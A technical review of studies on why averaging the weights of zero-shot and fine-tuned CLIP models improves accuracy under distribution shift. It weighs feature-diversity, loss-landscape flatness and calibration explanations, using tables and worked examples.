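In *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, Lin and colleagues sorted test images into eight groups by whether the zero-shot model, the fine-tuned model and their mixture each classified them correctly. They used the small CLIP model with every layer fine-tuned.

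Two of the groups matter most for the feature account. Images that both models get right and the mixture gets wrong make up about 0.5% of every dataset. Images that both models get wrong and the mixture gets right are a much larger group, especially under distribution shift. Lin and colleagues subtract the first share from the second, treating the 0.5% as an estimate of the random changes that come from averaging the weights of a nonlinear network. They describe the remainder as substantial on each of the five shifts.

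The next table gives the net gain of the equal mixture over the better endpoint, which is the figure to compare with that remainder.

| Test set | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Equal mixture | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.3 | 81.3 | 81.7 | 0.4 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 61.9 | 70.9 | 72.8 | 1.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.6 | 65.6 | 78.7 | 1.1 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 48.2 | 46.3 | 53.9 | 5.7 |
| ObjectNet | 53.0 | 49.6 | 57.3 | 4.3 |
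| ImageNet-A | 49.8 | 36.7 | 52.2 | 2.4 |

On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, the remainder is larger than the net gain, so it exceeds 1.1% of the images in one dataset and 2.4% in the other. The remainder can be larger because the mixture also misclassifies some of the images that exactly one model gets right. (One passage in the paper's appendix implies ImageNet Sketch instead of ImageNet-A.)

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images. Both models are right on 500, only the zero-shot model on 100, only the fine-tuned model on 60, and neither on 340. The zero-shot model is the better endpoint, with 600 right answers. The mixture is right on 495 of the images that both models get right, 90 of the 160 that only one gets right, and 30 of the 340 that neither gets right. That makes 615, a net gain of 1.5 points over the zero-shot model. The remainder is larger, at 3.0 − 0.5 = 2.5 points, because the mixture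 gets 10 fewer of the 160 images right than the zero-shot model does.

The net gain is the remainder plus the mixture's gain or loss on contested images, so if the remainder exceeds the net gain, the mixture must be doing worse than the better endpoint on those images. Lin and colleagues trace this loss to the fine-tuned model's confidence. For each image, they computed each model's margin, the probability it gives the right category minus the highest probability it gives a wrong one. Where only the zero-shot model is right, the fine-tuned model's margin is so negative that the two margins add up to less than zero, so the mixture tends to follow the fine-tuned model's wrong prediction.

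### What the counts say about shared mistakes

On average over the five shifts, the zero-shot model and the mixture are both right on 10.6% of images that the fine-tuned model gets wrong. Combined with the models' accuracies, this figure gives an upper limit on how many mistakes the zero-shot and fine-tuned models share. The zero-shot model averages 58.1% and the fine-tuned model 53.8%, a gap of 4.3 points. Since only the zero-shot model is right on at least 10.6% of images, only the fine-tuned model is right on at least 6.3%. Both are therefore wrong on at most 35.6%, which is 85% of the zero-shot model's mistakes. This limit is compatible with the overlap of about 80% implied by the location of this model's accuracy peak, but also with much less overlap.

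The mixture averages 63.0%, which is 9.2 points better than the fine-tuned model. The same figures imply that the images only the mixture gets right are roughly cancelled out by those the fine-tuned model gets right and the mixture gets wrong. The second group comes out 0.9 points larger, but this difference depends on rounded figures. Nearly all of the 9.2 points therefore correspond to images that the zero-shot model already got right. The images that only the mixture gets right may matter more for its 4.9-point gain over the zero-shot model, but the counts are not enough to determine this.

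These images also can't prove the feature account, because the two models' wrong answers could differ for reasons other than spurious features. With 1,000 categories, many of them similar breeds of dog, the right answer may often rank second for both models. The shrinkage account can explain the same pattern if fine-tuning moves the prediction from one wrong category past the right one to another wrong category.

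For comparison, it would be useful to count such images for two models fine-tuned on the same data, and to count the cases where both models gave the *same* wrong answer and the mixture was right. An output ensemble can't correct a wrong answer that both models share, so the second count would show how much of the effect comes from averaging weights in particular.

### Heat maps

Lin and colleagues also compared the models using Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that contributed most to a network's score for a category. They report that the zero-shot and fine-tuned models rely on different features and that the mixture uses a more diverse set.

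The heat maps are weak evidence for the feature account. They show which regions of an image influence a network's prediction, but one region can contain several features. If two models both highlight a dog's body, one may be using its shape and the other its fur, while two models that highlight different parts of the dog may both be using its shape. The maps also don't show whether a highlighted feature would fail under another distribution. The blacked-out patches in MultiColorMNIST gave stronger evidence on this point. The maps cover only a few photographs, so they don't measure how often the pattern occurs.

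Lin and colleagues also cite experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li in which networks of the same design, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, learned different features. A fine-tuned model starts from the zero-shot model's weights, so the finding may not apply to that pair.

### Partners that share no weights with CLIP

If different mistakes are enough to produce the gain, zero-shot CLIP should also benefit from being mixed with an unrelated model. Wortsman and colleagues tested this with EfficientNet-L2 and the smaller EfficientNet-B6, which is about as accurate on ImageNet as fine-tuned CLIP. The table compares equal mixtures of the large zero-shot model, which averages 73.3% under shift, with each of three partners: fine-tuned CLIP and the two EfficientNets.

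| Partner and method | Partner on ImageNet | Partner under shift | Mixture on ImageNet | Mixture under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned CLIP, weight average | 86.2 | 68.6 | 86.8 | 76.9 |
| EfficientNet-B6, output ensemble | 86.5 | 62.3 | 86.2 | 75.9 |
| EfficientNet-L2, output ensemble | 88.3 | 71.5 | 87.4 | 78.8 |

B6 is 6.3 points worse than fine-tuned CLIP under shift, but its mixture is only one point worse. The strong claim holds for both EfficientNets on the shift average. Shrinkage and flatness cannot explain these gains, because the models have different architectures and no path connects their weights. Mistakes that differ between the models are therefore enough to produce an effect of this size.

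The result doesn't prove that CLIP's weight average works for the same reason. The B6 mixture beats the better model by 2.9 points on ImageNet Sketch, but by only 0.2 on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet.

### Averages of several fine-tuned models

Ramé and colleagues measured diversity among fine-tuned networks. They again used OfficeHome with the art style held out, and averaged between two and nine sets of weights. Some sets came from separate runs, and others were checkpoints saved every 50 batches during one run. These averages don't include the pretrained network, so the results don't directly cover the mixture of a zero-shot and a fine-tuned model.

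The first experiment tested the prediction that a weight average behaves like an output ensemble of the same networks. Their accuracies were close, with the weight average slightly but consistently better. This supports the approximation lemma, although two methods with similar accuracy can still give different answers on individual images.

They then measured diversity as the number of errors that only one of two models makes, divided by the number that both make. If two models are each wrong on 300 of 1,000 images and share 200 of those errors, the ratio is 200/200 = 1. If they share only 100, it is 400/100 = 4. The weight average's gain in accuracy over the mean of its members increased with this ratio, and the increase was steeper when there were more members.

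The variance formula predicts both results. Subtracting the expected error of the average from the expected error of one member, and ignoring the locality term, gives

gain = ((M−1)/M)·(variance − covariance).

The factor (M−1)/M is 0.5 for two networks and 0.89 for nine, so the same amount of disagreement should have about 1.8 times as much effect with nine. Networks from separate runs were more diverse than checkpoints from one run. When the researchers ranked 60 sets of weights by validation accuracy and averaged more and more of them, both kinds of average improved, but the average from separate runs gradually pulled ahead.

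### Results on DomainBed

The table breaks down the DomainBed averages by image collection. All runs started from a last layer trained beforehand. The single run is the one with the best validation accuracy out of 20. The single-run average combines the checkpoints from batch 100 onward.

| Collection | Single run | Single-run average | Output ensemble, 20 runs | Weight average, 20 runs | Weight average, 60 runs |
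|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.9 | 87.8 | 88.1 | 88.7 | 89.0 |
| VLCS | 78.1 | 78.5 | 78.5 | 78.4 | 78.6 |
| OfficeHome | 69.4 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 72.1 | 72.8 |
| TerraIncognita | 50.4 | 51.4 | 50.8 | 51.4 | 51.9 |
| DomainNet | 44.3 | 46.6 | 47.0 | 47.4 | 47.7 |
| Mean | 65.6 | 67.1 | 67.2 | 67.6 | 68.0 |

The weight average of 60 runs was the best method on the benchmark at the time, 1.1 points above the previous record. Averaging checkpoints from one run, which share a starting point, settings and order of images, already adds 1.5 points. Averaging 20 separate runs adds another 0.5, so diversity between runs accounts for only about a quarter of the gain. On VLCS the two kinds of average score almost the same.

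### What a correlation with diversity can prove

The correlation between diversity and gain is partly arithmetic. With squared error, the error of an output ensemble equals its members' mean error minus the mean squared distance between their predictions and the ensemble's. In the earlier example with predictions of 0.6 and 1.2, the members' mean error is 0.10 and the average's is 0.01. The gain of 0.09 is the squared distance of each prediction from their average. This is true whether the models disagree because they use different features, saw the images in a different order or trained badly.

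The correlation that Ramé and colleagues found therefore supports the claims that accuracy behaves roughly like squared error here and that weight averages behave roughly like output ensembles, but it can't show why the networks disagree.

It also doesn't test the strong claim, because the gain is measured against the mean member, not the best one. Adding a bad model can raise both diversity and this gain. The error ratio also depends on accuracy. Two models with independent errors have a ratio of 18 if each is wrong 10% of the time, but 4.7 if each is wrong 30% of the time.

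A causal test would change diversity while keeping the members' accuracy fixed. Ramé and colleagues come closest in an experiment that mixed training methods on the art pictures. Averaging the weights of 20 runs scored 67.3% with ordinary training, 67.8% with Mixup, which trains on blends of images, and 67.7% with Coral, which encourages similar features across the training sources. An average that mixed runs from all three methods scored 68.4%. The 0.6-point gain over the best single method is in the predicted direction, but the standard deviations are between 0.2 and 0.6 points. The members' accuracy also differed between methods, with single runs scoring 62.9% with ordinary training and 64.4% with Coral.

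### Aligned updates and a single fine-tuned model

*Model soups need only one ingredient* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the idea that diversity helps. It tested the strong claim by merging pairs from 70 CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings and comparing each merge with the better model of its pair. A substantial fraction of the 2,415 merges did worse than the better model on both ImageNet and the five shifts. Only some pairs improved on both, and the paper reports that their weight changes from fine-tuning pointed in similar directions.

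The merging rule, Model Stock, may have influenced this result. It averages the two weight changes in each layer and multiplies the average by 2s/(1+s), where s is the cosine similarity between the changes (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles). If both changes have the same length, the merged layer lies 84% of that length from the pretrained weights when s = 0.8, but only 26% when s = 0.2. Poorly aligned pairs therefore end up close to the zero-shot model, which is less accurate on ImageNet, and this could lower their scores even if averaging itself did no harm. The layer-by-layer evidence is also limited, because it compares one randomly chosen successful pair with one unsuccessful pair.

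Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues started with the model that was most accurate on ImageNet and added another only if its weight change was similar enough to those already included. The resulting average performed about as well as one that chose its members by validation accuracy. Similar weight changes therefore identify models that are safe to average, which is what locality requires. This doesn't show that similar mistakes help, because the study didn't measure shared errors, and two networks whose weight changes point mostly the same way can still err on different images.

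MonoSoup uses a single fine-tuned model. In each layer, it splits the weight change from fine-tuning into a few strong directions and many weak ones, then scales each part by its own coefficient, calculated from the weights alone. On CLIP models, this raised average accuracy under shift by about one point over the strongest baseline, and by up to eight points on weaker fine-tuned models. Accuracy under shift can therefore improve without disagreement between separately fine-tuned models. The method still depends on the pretrained weights, because shrinking part of the weight change moves the network back toward them in those directions.

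For 20 smaller image tasks, a few of the strongest directions of the weight change were enough for full performance. For ImageNet, however, discarding the weakest directions lowered accuracy on both ImageNet and the shifted sets, even when the remaining directions held 95% of the change's energy (the sum of the directions' squared strengths). What CLIP learns from ImageNet is therefore spread over many small changes. This is consistent with a model that has many features, but the experiment doesn't show which of them are spurious.

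## Measurements of flatness in the loss landscape

The flatness account is based on the models' weights instead of their mistakes. The loss landscape is the loss as a function of the weights. Sharpness is how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly, and a region where the loss barely rises is flat. New data change the landscape. A model in the middle of a wide flat region may still have a low loss, while a model near the edge may not.

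Suppose a network has two weights, and its loss is low inside a circle of radius 1 and high outside it. Two trained models lie just inside the circle, at (0.95, 0) and (−0.95, 0), and their average is at (0, 0). A shift in the data then moves the circle down by 0.5. Both models are now 1.07 from its centre, so their loss is high, but the average is 0.5 away and its loss is still low. Flatness can therefore explain, at least in principle, how an average beats both models after a shift even when all three had the same loss before it.

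After finding no loss barrier between networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, Neyshabur and colleagues similarly conjectured that mixing the weights of two solutions from one basin could give a solution that is nearer the basin's centre and generalises better than either. They define a basin as a convex region in which the loss is nearly constant and outside which it rises.

Two networks fine-tuned on the same task fit this picture better than a zero-shot model and its fine-tuned version. Zero-shot CLIP is much less accurate on ImageNet than fine-tuned CLIP, so on the reference data it is partway up the slope of the basin. On several language tasks, *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* found that a straight low-loss path between two models can be a sign that they generalise in the same way under shift. Models that share a basin are safe to average, but they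 may therefore be less likely to correct each other's mistakes.

### The argument for flat minima

Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*, gave the flatness account a theorem. They define the robust loss as the highest training loss at any point within a distance γ of the weights. It is low only if the loss is low at the weights and stays low around them. With high probability,

loss on the new data < robust loss + ½·divergence + confidence term.

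The divergence measures how much the new inputs differ from the training inputs. It is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of inputs, so it ranges from 0 to 2. The confidence term depends on γ and the amount of training data. The theorem assumes that each input has the same right answer under both distributions, so it doesn't cover correlation shift.

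Their method, SWAD, averages the weights from every training step between the point where validation loss stops improving and the point where it starts to rise clearly. To measure flatness on PACS, a collection of pictures in four styles, they took 100 random points at a fixed distance from each solution and averaged the rise in loss. In every comparison, SWAD's solution was flatter than those from ordinary training, from an older method that averages fewer checkpoints, and from sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains the network to keep the highest loss near its current weights low.

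They also plotted the loss on the plane through three checkpoints from one run. The checkpoints lay on the edge of a flat region and their average lay near its centre, for both the training images and the style left out of training. This is the most direct support for the flatness account, but it covers only checkpoints from a single run, not mixtures with the pretrained model.

### Three objections

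Ramé and colleagues argue that flatness doesn't fully explain why averaging works under distribution shift.

Their first objection is to the theorem. The robust loss and the divergence are separate terms in a sum, so a flatter solution lowers the bound by the same amount whether the shift is large or absent. For large shifts, the bound also holds for any model, flat or sharp. Cha and colleagues scale the loss to lie between 0 and 1, and their bound includes half the divergence. If no drawing could be mistaken for a training photograph, the divergence is 2, so that term alone is 1, the highest possible loss. This weakens the proof, but flatness could still help for reasons that the theorem doesn't capture.

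The second objection is that SAM does worse than averaging, though it should do at least as well if flatness is what matters. Ramé and colleagues tested this on OfficeHome, again with the art style held out, and measured flatness by the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature of the loss over all directions. SAM was about as flat as a moving average of the weights on both the training pictures and the art, but less accurate on the art. Cha and colleagues found that SAM averaged 64.5% accuracy over the five DomainBed collections, compared with 66.9% for SWAD and 63.3% for ordinary training.

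But the two groups' flatness measurements disagree. On PACS, SWAD was both flatter and more accurate than SAM, as the flatness account predicts. The groups used different images, averaging methods and measures of flatness, so the strength of this objection depends on which measure is relevant.

The third objection concerns combining SAM with averaging. Ramé and colleagues cite earlier work in which the combination helped on unshifted data. On the art pictures, it found a flatter solution than either method alone but was no more accurate than averaging. They then applied SAM in each run that they average in DiWA. The table gives accuracy on art in per cent.

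| | Ordinary training | With SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Single run | 62.9 | 63.5 |
| Weight average, selected runs | 66.7 | 65.4 |
| Weight average, 20 runs | 67.3 | 66.7 |
| Weight average, 60 runs | 67.7 | 67.4 |

SAM helped the single run slightly and made every average worse. The differences are small, but the pattern also appears on DomainBed, where adding SAM lowered SWAD's average from 66.9% to 65.5%. (Those combined runs used SAM's default settings, so tuning might have narrowed the gap.)

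Both groups explain this by lower diversity. Cha and colleagues conjectured that SAM makes the weights visited during training less diverse. Ramé and colleagues then found that two checkpoints from a SAM run made less diverse mistakes than two from an ordinary run. The ensemble account predicts that averaging such checkpoints will help less, while the flatness theorem predicts that extra flatness will help.

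### Sharpness and accuracy in fine-tuned CLIP models

If flatness matters, flatter models should do better under distribution shift. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested this on a pretrained CLIP model and 71 versions of it fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings.

Ordinary sharpness can differ between networks that compute the same function. For example, in a network that outputs a·b·x, the weights a = b = 1 and the weights a = 10, b = 0.1 give the same output for every x. But adding 0.1 to b raises the output by 10% in the first case and doubles it in the second, so the second network looks much sharper. Adaptive sharpness avoids this by changing each weight in proportion to its size. A 10% change in b then has the same effect in both networks.

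Worst-case sharpness uses the most harmful weight change within a given radius, while average-case sharpness uses random changes. The radius varies between measures. Some measures also rescale each image's logits to a standard spread, because otherwise a model's confidence affects its sharpness.

They report Kendall's τ between sharpness and test error, which is the share of model pairs in which the sharper model has the higher error, minus the share in which it has the lower error. The flatness account predicts a positive τ. A τ of −0.6 means the sharper model had the lower error in 80% of pairs. The table shows four of their twelve measures for the CLIP models.

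| Measure and radius | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, rescaled logits, 0.002 | 0.04 | −0.10 | −0.39 | −0.28 | −0.47 | −0.41 |
| Worst case, raw logits, 0.002 | 0.20 | 0.08 | −0.51 | −0.18 | −0.51 | −0.58 |
| Average case, raw logits, 0.001 | 0.13 | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.26 | −0.60 | −0.67 |
| Average case, rescaled logits, 0.004 | −0.19 | −0.21 | 0.26 | −0.03 | 0.06 | 0.23 |

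On ImageNet, τ is between −0.21 and 0.20 for all twelve measures, so sharpness is only weakly related to accuracy there. On the four test sets furthest from ImageNet (the last four columns), 44 of the 48 coefficients are negative, which means sharper models usually did better under shift. This is the opposite of what the flatness account predicts.

This doesn't show that sharpness helps, because the learning rate could cause both the flatness and the errors. High learning rates tend to produce flatter solutions, but they also move the network further from CLIP's original features, which hold up well under shift. A fairer test would compare models fine-tuned with the same learning rate.

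The sign of τ can also depend on how sharpness is measured, so results from a single measure can support or contradict the flatness account. For 56 image classifiers trained on ImageNet from random weights, average-case sharpness with rescaled logits gave a τ of 0.29 to 0.46 on all six test sets, as the flatness account predicts. With raw logits and the smallest radius, τ for the same models was −0.40 to −0.60.

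*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima (2025)* found a similar problem outside fine-tuning. It compared networks trained with and without weight decay, data augmentation and SAM. Networks trained with these methods often ended in sharper minima but still generalised better. Among the networks trained without them, flatter minima were associated with a smaller gap between training and test performance. Because SAM can lead to a sharper solution, results from SAM are evidence about flatness only where researchers have also measured flatness.

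### Sharpness along the path

The comparisons so far are between separately trained models. *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (Abdollahpoorrostam, 2024) instead measured sharpness on the path between zero-shot CLIP and nine versions fine-tuned on ImageNet, with ImageNet-A as the shifted test set. For some of the nine, a mixture was clearly more accurate than the zero-shot model, but for others, which the paper calls failure modes, no mixture was. Whether the strong claim holds therefore depends on how the model was fine-tuned, even for CLIP on a test set where the gains are often large.

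Overall sharpness did not predict which mixtures would do well, and flatter ones tended to do worse. The measurement used a radius of 1.0, meaning random noise with a standard deviation equal to each weight's size, whereas Andriushchenko and colleagues used radii of 0.001 to 0.004 on their CLIP models. Measurements with noise this large provide little evidence about the loss landscape immediately around a model.

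Abdollahpoorrostam then examined single layers in four of the models, two failure modes and two with large gains. The method perturbs one layer of the fine-tuned model, mixes the result with the zero-shot model and measures the sharpness. Both failure modes had at least one layer with sharpness close to zero. In the models with large gains, such a layer appeared at the mixture with the highest accuracy, after which accuracy fell. Abdollahpoorrostam calls these straggler layers and concludes that their sharpness captures how well the mixture generalises. Setting a random half of the weights in these layers to zero before mixing prevented accuracy from collapsing in two failure modes.

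If this result holds, the warning sign is a layer that is too flat, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that flat regions are good. But four models and one test set can't establish a general rule, and the paper presents the layer results as curves without measuring how well they predict accuracy. It also measures sharpness on labelled examples of the shifted data, and anyone who has those could measure the accuracy of the mixtures directly.

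### Distance from the centre of the fine-tuned weights

According to the flatness account, the average also lies nearer the centre of the low-loss region. *Model Stock* tested this by fine-tuning a small CLIP model on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, and treating the average of all 50 networks as the centre. Each network was almost exactly the same distance from it. The table shows how accuracy changed as averaging more networks brought the average closer to the centre.

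| Networks averaged | Distance from centre | ImageNet | Average under shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.13 | 79.72 | 46.37 |
| 2 | 9.19 | 80.24 | 47.76 |
| 3 | 7.44 | 80.35 | 48.18 |
| 5 | 5.63 | 80.47 | 48.53 |
| 50 | about 0 | 80.59 | 48.85 |

Accuracy rises steadily on both ImageNet and the shifted sets as the distance from the centre falls. A map of test error on ImageNet also shows the fine-tuned model at the edge of the low-error region and the lowest error near the centre. But the ensemble account predicts the same pattern. When M networks are averaged, the squared distance from the centre and the variance term in the formula for an ensemble's error both fall in proportion to 1/M. Averaging two networks removes about half of the squared distance and gives 56% of the total gain under shift, so the table fits both accounts.

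In another test from the same paper, the researchers added random noise to the central weights, matching its size in each layer to the spread of the fine-tuned networks. The resulting networks were about as accurate on ImageNet as trained networks at a similar distance from the centre. Differences between runs that vary only in their seed therefore seem to act mostly like noise rather than like separate sets of useful features. The test didn't cover shifted data.

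The same geometry also predicts where the path comes closest to the centre. In each layer, the lines from the centre to the pretrained weights and to a fine-tuned network meet at a right angle, so the closest point is at α = s, where s is the cosine similarity between the weight changes of two fine-tuned networks. If s is 0.5, the equal mixture is closest. Mixing with the pretrained weights can therefore bring a fine-tuned network closer to the centre, which would explain why the mixture improves on the fine-tuned endpoint.

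Beating the zero-shot model takes more than this. *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* (Buades and Lisani, 2026) compares several ways to combine a small pretrained CLIP model with two fine-tuned versions. The last column is the average over ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet Sketch.

| Model | ImageNet | Average of three shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 63.3 | 47.2 |
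| First fine-tuned model | 78.2 | 41.3 |
| Second fine-tuned model | 78.4 | 41.9 |
| Average of the two fine-tuned models | 79.0 | 43.6 |
| Model Stock, which also mixes in the zero-shot weights | 79.7 | 48.9 |

The average of the two fine-tuned models beat both of them but was 3.7 points worse than the zero-shot model under shift. The result beat all three only after the zero-shot weights were added. Model Stock's rule is designed to move the weights toward the centre, but it also moves them toward the pretrained model, so this comparison can't separate the two effects. Buades and Lisani also tried a search that moved the weights toward or away from the pretrained model and kept any move that raised accuracy on held-out ImageNet images. The resulting model reached 47.5% under shift, barely above the zero-shot model.

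### Why a flat path is not enough

The lack of a hump in the loss along the path between two models explains only why averaging them does no harm. If the loss were completely flat along the path, every mixture would have the same loss as the endpoints. For a mixture to beat both models, the loss must curve, falling from each end toward a low point in between.

Suppose the two endpoints have equal loss and the loss between them is a parabola with second derivative k with respect to α. The loss of the equal mixture is then k/8 lower than that of the endpoints, so more curvature along the path means a larger gain. For an output ensemble with squared error, k is twice the average squared difference between the two models' predictions, and flatness in other directions does not affect it.

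The circle example has the same property. The average wins there because the shift leaves both models outside the low-loss region, on opposite sides of it. A flatness explanation would have to show why real shifts put the zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP models in that position, and we can't learn this by measuring how sharply the loss rises around each model.

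## Calibration measurements

When two models disagree, their average tends to follow the one with the larger gap between its logits, whether or not that model is more reliable. Calibration measurements can detect this problem by comparing a model's confidence, which is the highest probability it gives to any category, with how often it is right.

Researchers claim that a mixture is better calibrated than the fine-tuned model, and that the fine-tuned model's excess confidence reduces the accuracy the mixture can gain. Either claim could be true without the other, because a model can be well calibrated and still have mediocre accuracy.

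### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which Naeini and colleagues introduced, according to *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023). One sorts the test images into bins by confidence and compares each bin's mean confidence with its accuracy. With n_b of the n images in bin b,

ECE = Σ (n_b/n)·|accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|.

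Suppose a model classifies 100 images, and we use two bins.

| Bin | Images | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower confidence | 40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Higher confidence | 60 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.14, which some papers write as 14. Mean confidence over all the images is 0.78 and accuracy is 0.64, so the overall gap is also 0.14. If the model had been right on 80% of the lower bin, the ECE would still be 0.14, but the overall gap would be only 0.02, because underconfidence in one bin would cancel overconfidence in the other. Since cancellation can only shrink the overall gap, that gap is a lower bound on the ECE when a paper reports only mean confidence and accuracy.

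ECE doesn't measure accuracy. With ten equally common categories, a model that gives 10% to each is perfectly calibrated but no better than guessing. Temperature scaling, a standard correction, changes calibration without changing the model's answers. It divides all the logits by a constant T, usually the one that minimises cross-entropy on a set of labelled examples. With two categories whose logits are 3 and 1, the top category gets 88% at T = 1 and 73% at T = 2.

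### CLIP's calibration before and after fine-tuning

The largest gap between confidence and accuracy in these experiments is on ImageNet-A. Lin and colleagues plotted both for the small CLIP model and found the zero-shot model well calibrated and the fine-tuned model highly overconfident, especially under shift. On ImageNet-A, the fine-tuned model's accuracy is 0.37 and its mean confidence is above 0.7, so its ECE there must be at least 0.33.

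*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu and colleagues, 2024), a broader comparison of CLIP models, also found that fine-tuning consistently raised both accuracy and calibration error on every test set. An earlier version of the study, *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024), has "lower calibration error" in the corresponding sentence. This is probably a mistake, because the same passage describes a trade-off between calibration and accuracy.

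Both versions also report that zero-shot CLIP is not consistently better calibrated than other models. Its calibration depends on the source and amount of its pretraining data, and a few fine-tuned models were better calibrated than their zero-shot counterparts even before correction.

Studies of prompt tuning give more exceptions. Prompt tuning typically learns a few vectors to use in place of caption words such as "a photo of a", and leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP* (2024) measured ECE on categories left out of the tuning, averaged over eleven datasets. Zero-shot CLIP had an ECE of 4.43%. Three of seven tuning methods raised it, one of them to 13.84%, and the other four lowered it slightly, the best to 3.84%.

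Under distribution shift, the zero-shot model can be worse calibrated than tuned models. *M-PFT* (2026) averaged ECE over four of the shifted ImageNet sets, using the categories seen in tuning. Zero-shot CLIP had an ECE of 3.92%, the prompt-tuned baseline 3.00%, and the paper's method, which trains for better calibration, 2.03%.

These models differ from the fine-tuned endpoint of the path, since their weights barely change. But they show that the zero-shot model isn't necessarily the better calibrated endpoint.

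### Calibration along the path

Few researchers have published calibration error at several values of α. No one seems to have done so for CLIP on ImageNet and its shifted variants, so nobody can yet say whether the α with the lowest calibration error also gives the highest accuracy.

The closest evidence comes from language models. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu and colleagues, 2025) mixed pretrained Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 models with their instruction-tuned versions, which were trained further to follow users' requests. The study measured the mixtures' accuracy and ECE on tests that include graduate-level science questions and mathematics problems. According to the summary in *EpiCaR* (2026), instruction tuning made the models overconfident, and some mixture often beat both endpoints on accuracy while recovering much of the lost calibration.

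This supports the claim that a mixture can be better calibrated than the fine-tuned endpoint, but it doesn't show that any mixture is better calibrated than the pretrained model. Unlike the ImageNet experiments, the tests also don't separate reference data from shifted data.

Hu and colleagues used spherical interpolation for their main results and also checked linear mixing. Spherical interpolation follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. The arc and the line are nearly the same when the two sets of weights point in almost the same direction.

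Mixing should reduce overconfidence. Suppose there are two categories and the fine-tuned model favours "orange" by a logit gap of 6, which gives it 99.8% confidence. If the zero-shot model favours "lemon" by 2, the equal average of the logits favours "orange" by 2, with 88% confidence. If the zero-shot model also favours "orange" by 2, the average gap is 4 and the confidence is 98%. The average is less confident than the fine-tuned model in both cases, but the drop is much larger where the models disagree. The larger drop is appropriate because the fine-tuned model is probably wrong more often on those images.

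Higher accuracy also narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. The equal mixture gets 52.2% on ImageNet-A, so even if its mean confidence stayed at 0.7, the overall gap would fall from 0.33 to 0.18.

Mixing can also overshoot into underconfidence. Suppose we average the probabilities of two perfectly calibrated models. If one gives "lemon" 90% and the other gives "lemon" 40% and "orange" 60%, the models' average confidence is 75%, but their averaged prediction has a confidence of 65%. Averaging probabilities never raises mean confidence above the members' average, and it usually raises accuracy, so the result is underconfident. Calibration error could therefore fall and then rise again along the path.

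### Weight averages and output ensembles calibrate differently

In their model soups paper, Wortsman and colleagues found that output ensembles improve calibration but weight averages do not have the same effect. Training settings can also change calibration, so they compared an ensemble and a weight average of 20 fine-tuned models that differed only in their random seed.

This result weakens the claim that a weight average is nearly an output ensemble. If the two gave nearly the same logits, they would have nearly the same calibration. Similar accuracy doesn't show that the logits match, because two predictors can choose the same categories with very different confidence.

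The result doesn't show how averaging a zero-shot model with its fine-tuned version affects calibration. The 20 models had the same training and were probably overconfident to a similar degree, so their average didn't include a less confident model that could lower its confidence, as a zero-shot model could.

*BUMP* (2026) interpolated the weights of two CIFAR-10 classifiers, then averaged the resulting network's outputs with those of one of the original classifiers. When it averaged logits, this combination had the highest accuracy of the methods compared, for both partly and fully trained networks, and was modestly better calibrated than an average of the two original models' logits. When it averaged probabilities, the combination was slightly more accurate than an average of the original models' probabilities and almost as well calibrated. Interpolating weights therefore gave some benefit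 beyond output averaging alone, but neither classifier was a zero-shot model and the test data were not shifted.

### How the more confident model dominates

Overconfidence can also lower the mixture's accuracy. Suppose the zero-shot model gives "lemon" 70% and the fine-tuned model gives "orange" 95%. The logit gaps are 0.85 and 2.94, so an equal average predicts "orange". If the fine-tuned model is right only 60% of the time when it is 95% confident on this kind of image, its gap should be 0.41, and the average would predict "lemon".

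Lin and colleagues formalise this in Proposition 4, using the feature model. Their two classifiers each have two invariant and three spurious features, with none shared between them. They multiply both the mask and the linear layer of the fine-tuned classifier by a number λ, which multiplies its logits by λ². A λ above 1 makes the classifier more confident without changing its answers. With logits of 2, 1 and 1, the top category gets a probability of 57.6% at λ = 1 and about 99% at λ = √5.

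In the equal weight average, each of the fine-tuned model's features counts λ² times as much as one of the zero-shot model's. The zero-shot model can favor the right class by at most 5 features, when all its features agree. If λ² is above 5, it can never overturn the fine-tuned model's prediction, even one that is wrong by a single feature. The table lists the cases for p = 0.9, where p measures the size of the shift.

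| Fine-tuned model's three spurious features | Probability | Error, fine-tuned model alone | Error, mixture with λ² above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All point to one wrong class | 5.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Two point to one wrong class, one to the other | 16.2% | 50% | 6.75% |
| Any other combination | 78.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Overall | 100% | 13.5% | 6.5% |

With λ = 1, the mixture's error rate is 2.7%. Overconfidence therefore lowers accuracy by 3.8 points, about a third of the gain from averaging. The proposition's lower bound on this loss is 34p³/729, which is 3.4 points here.

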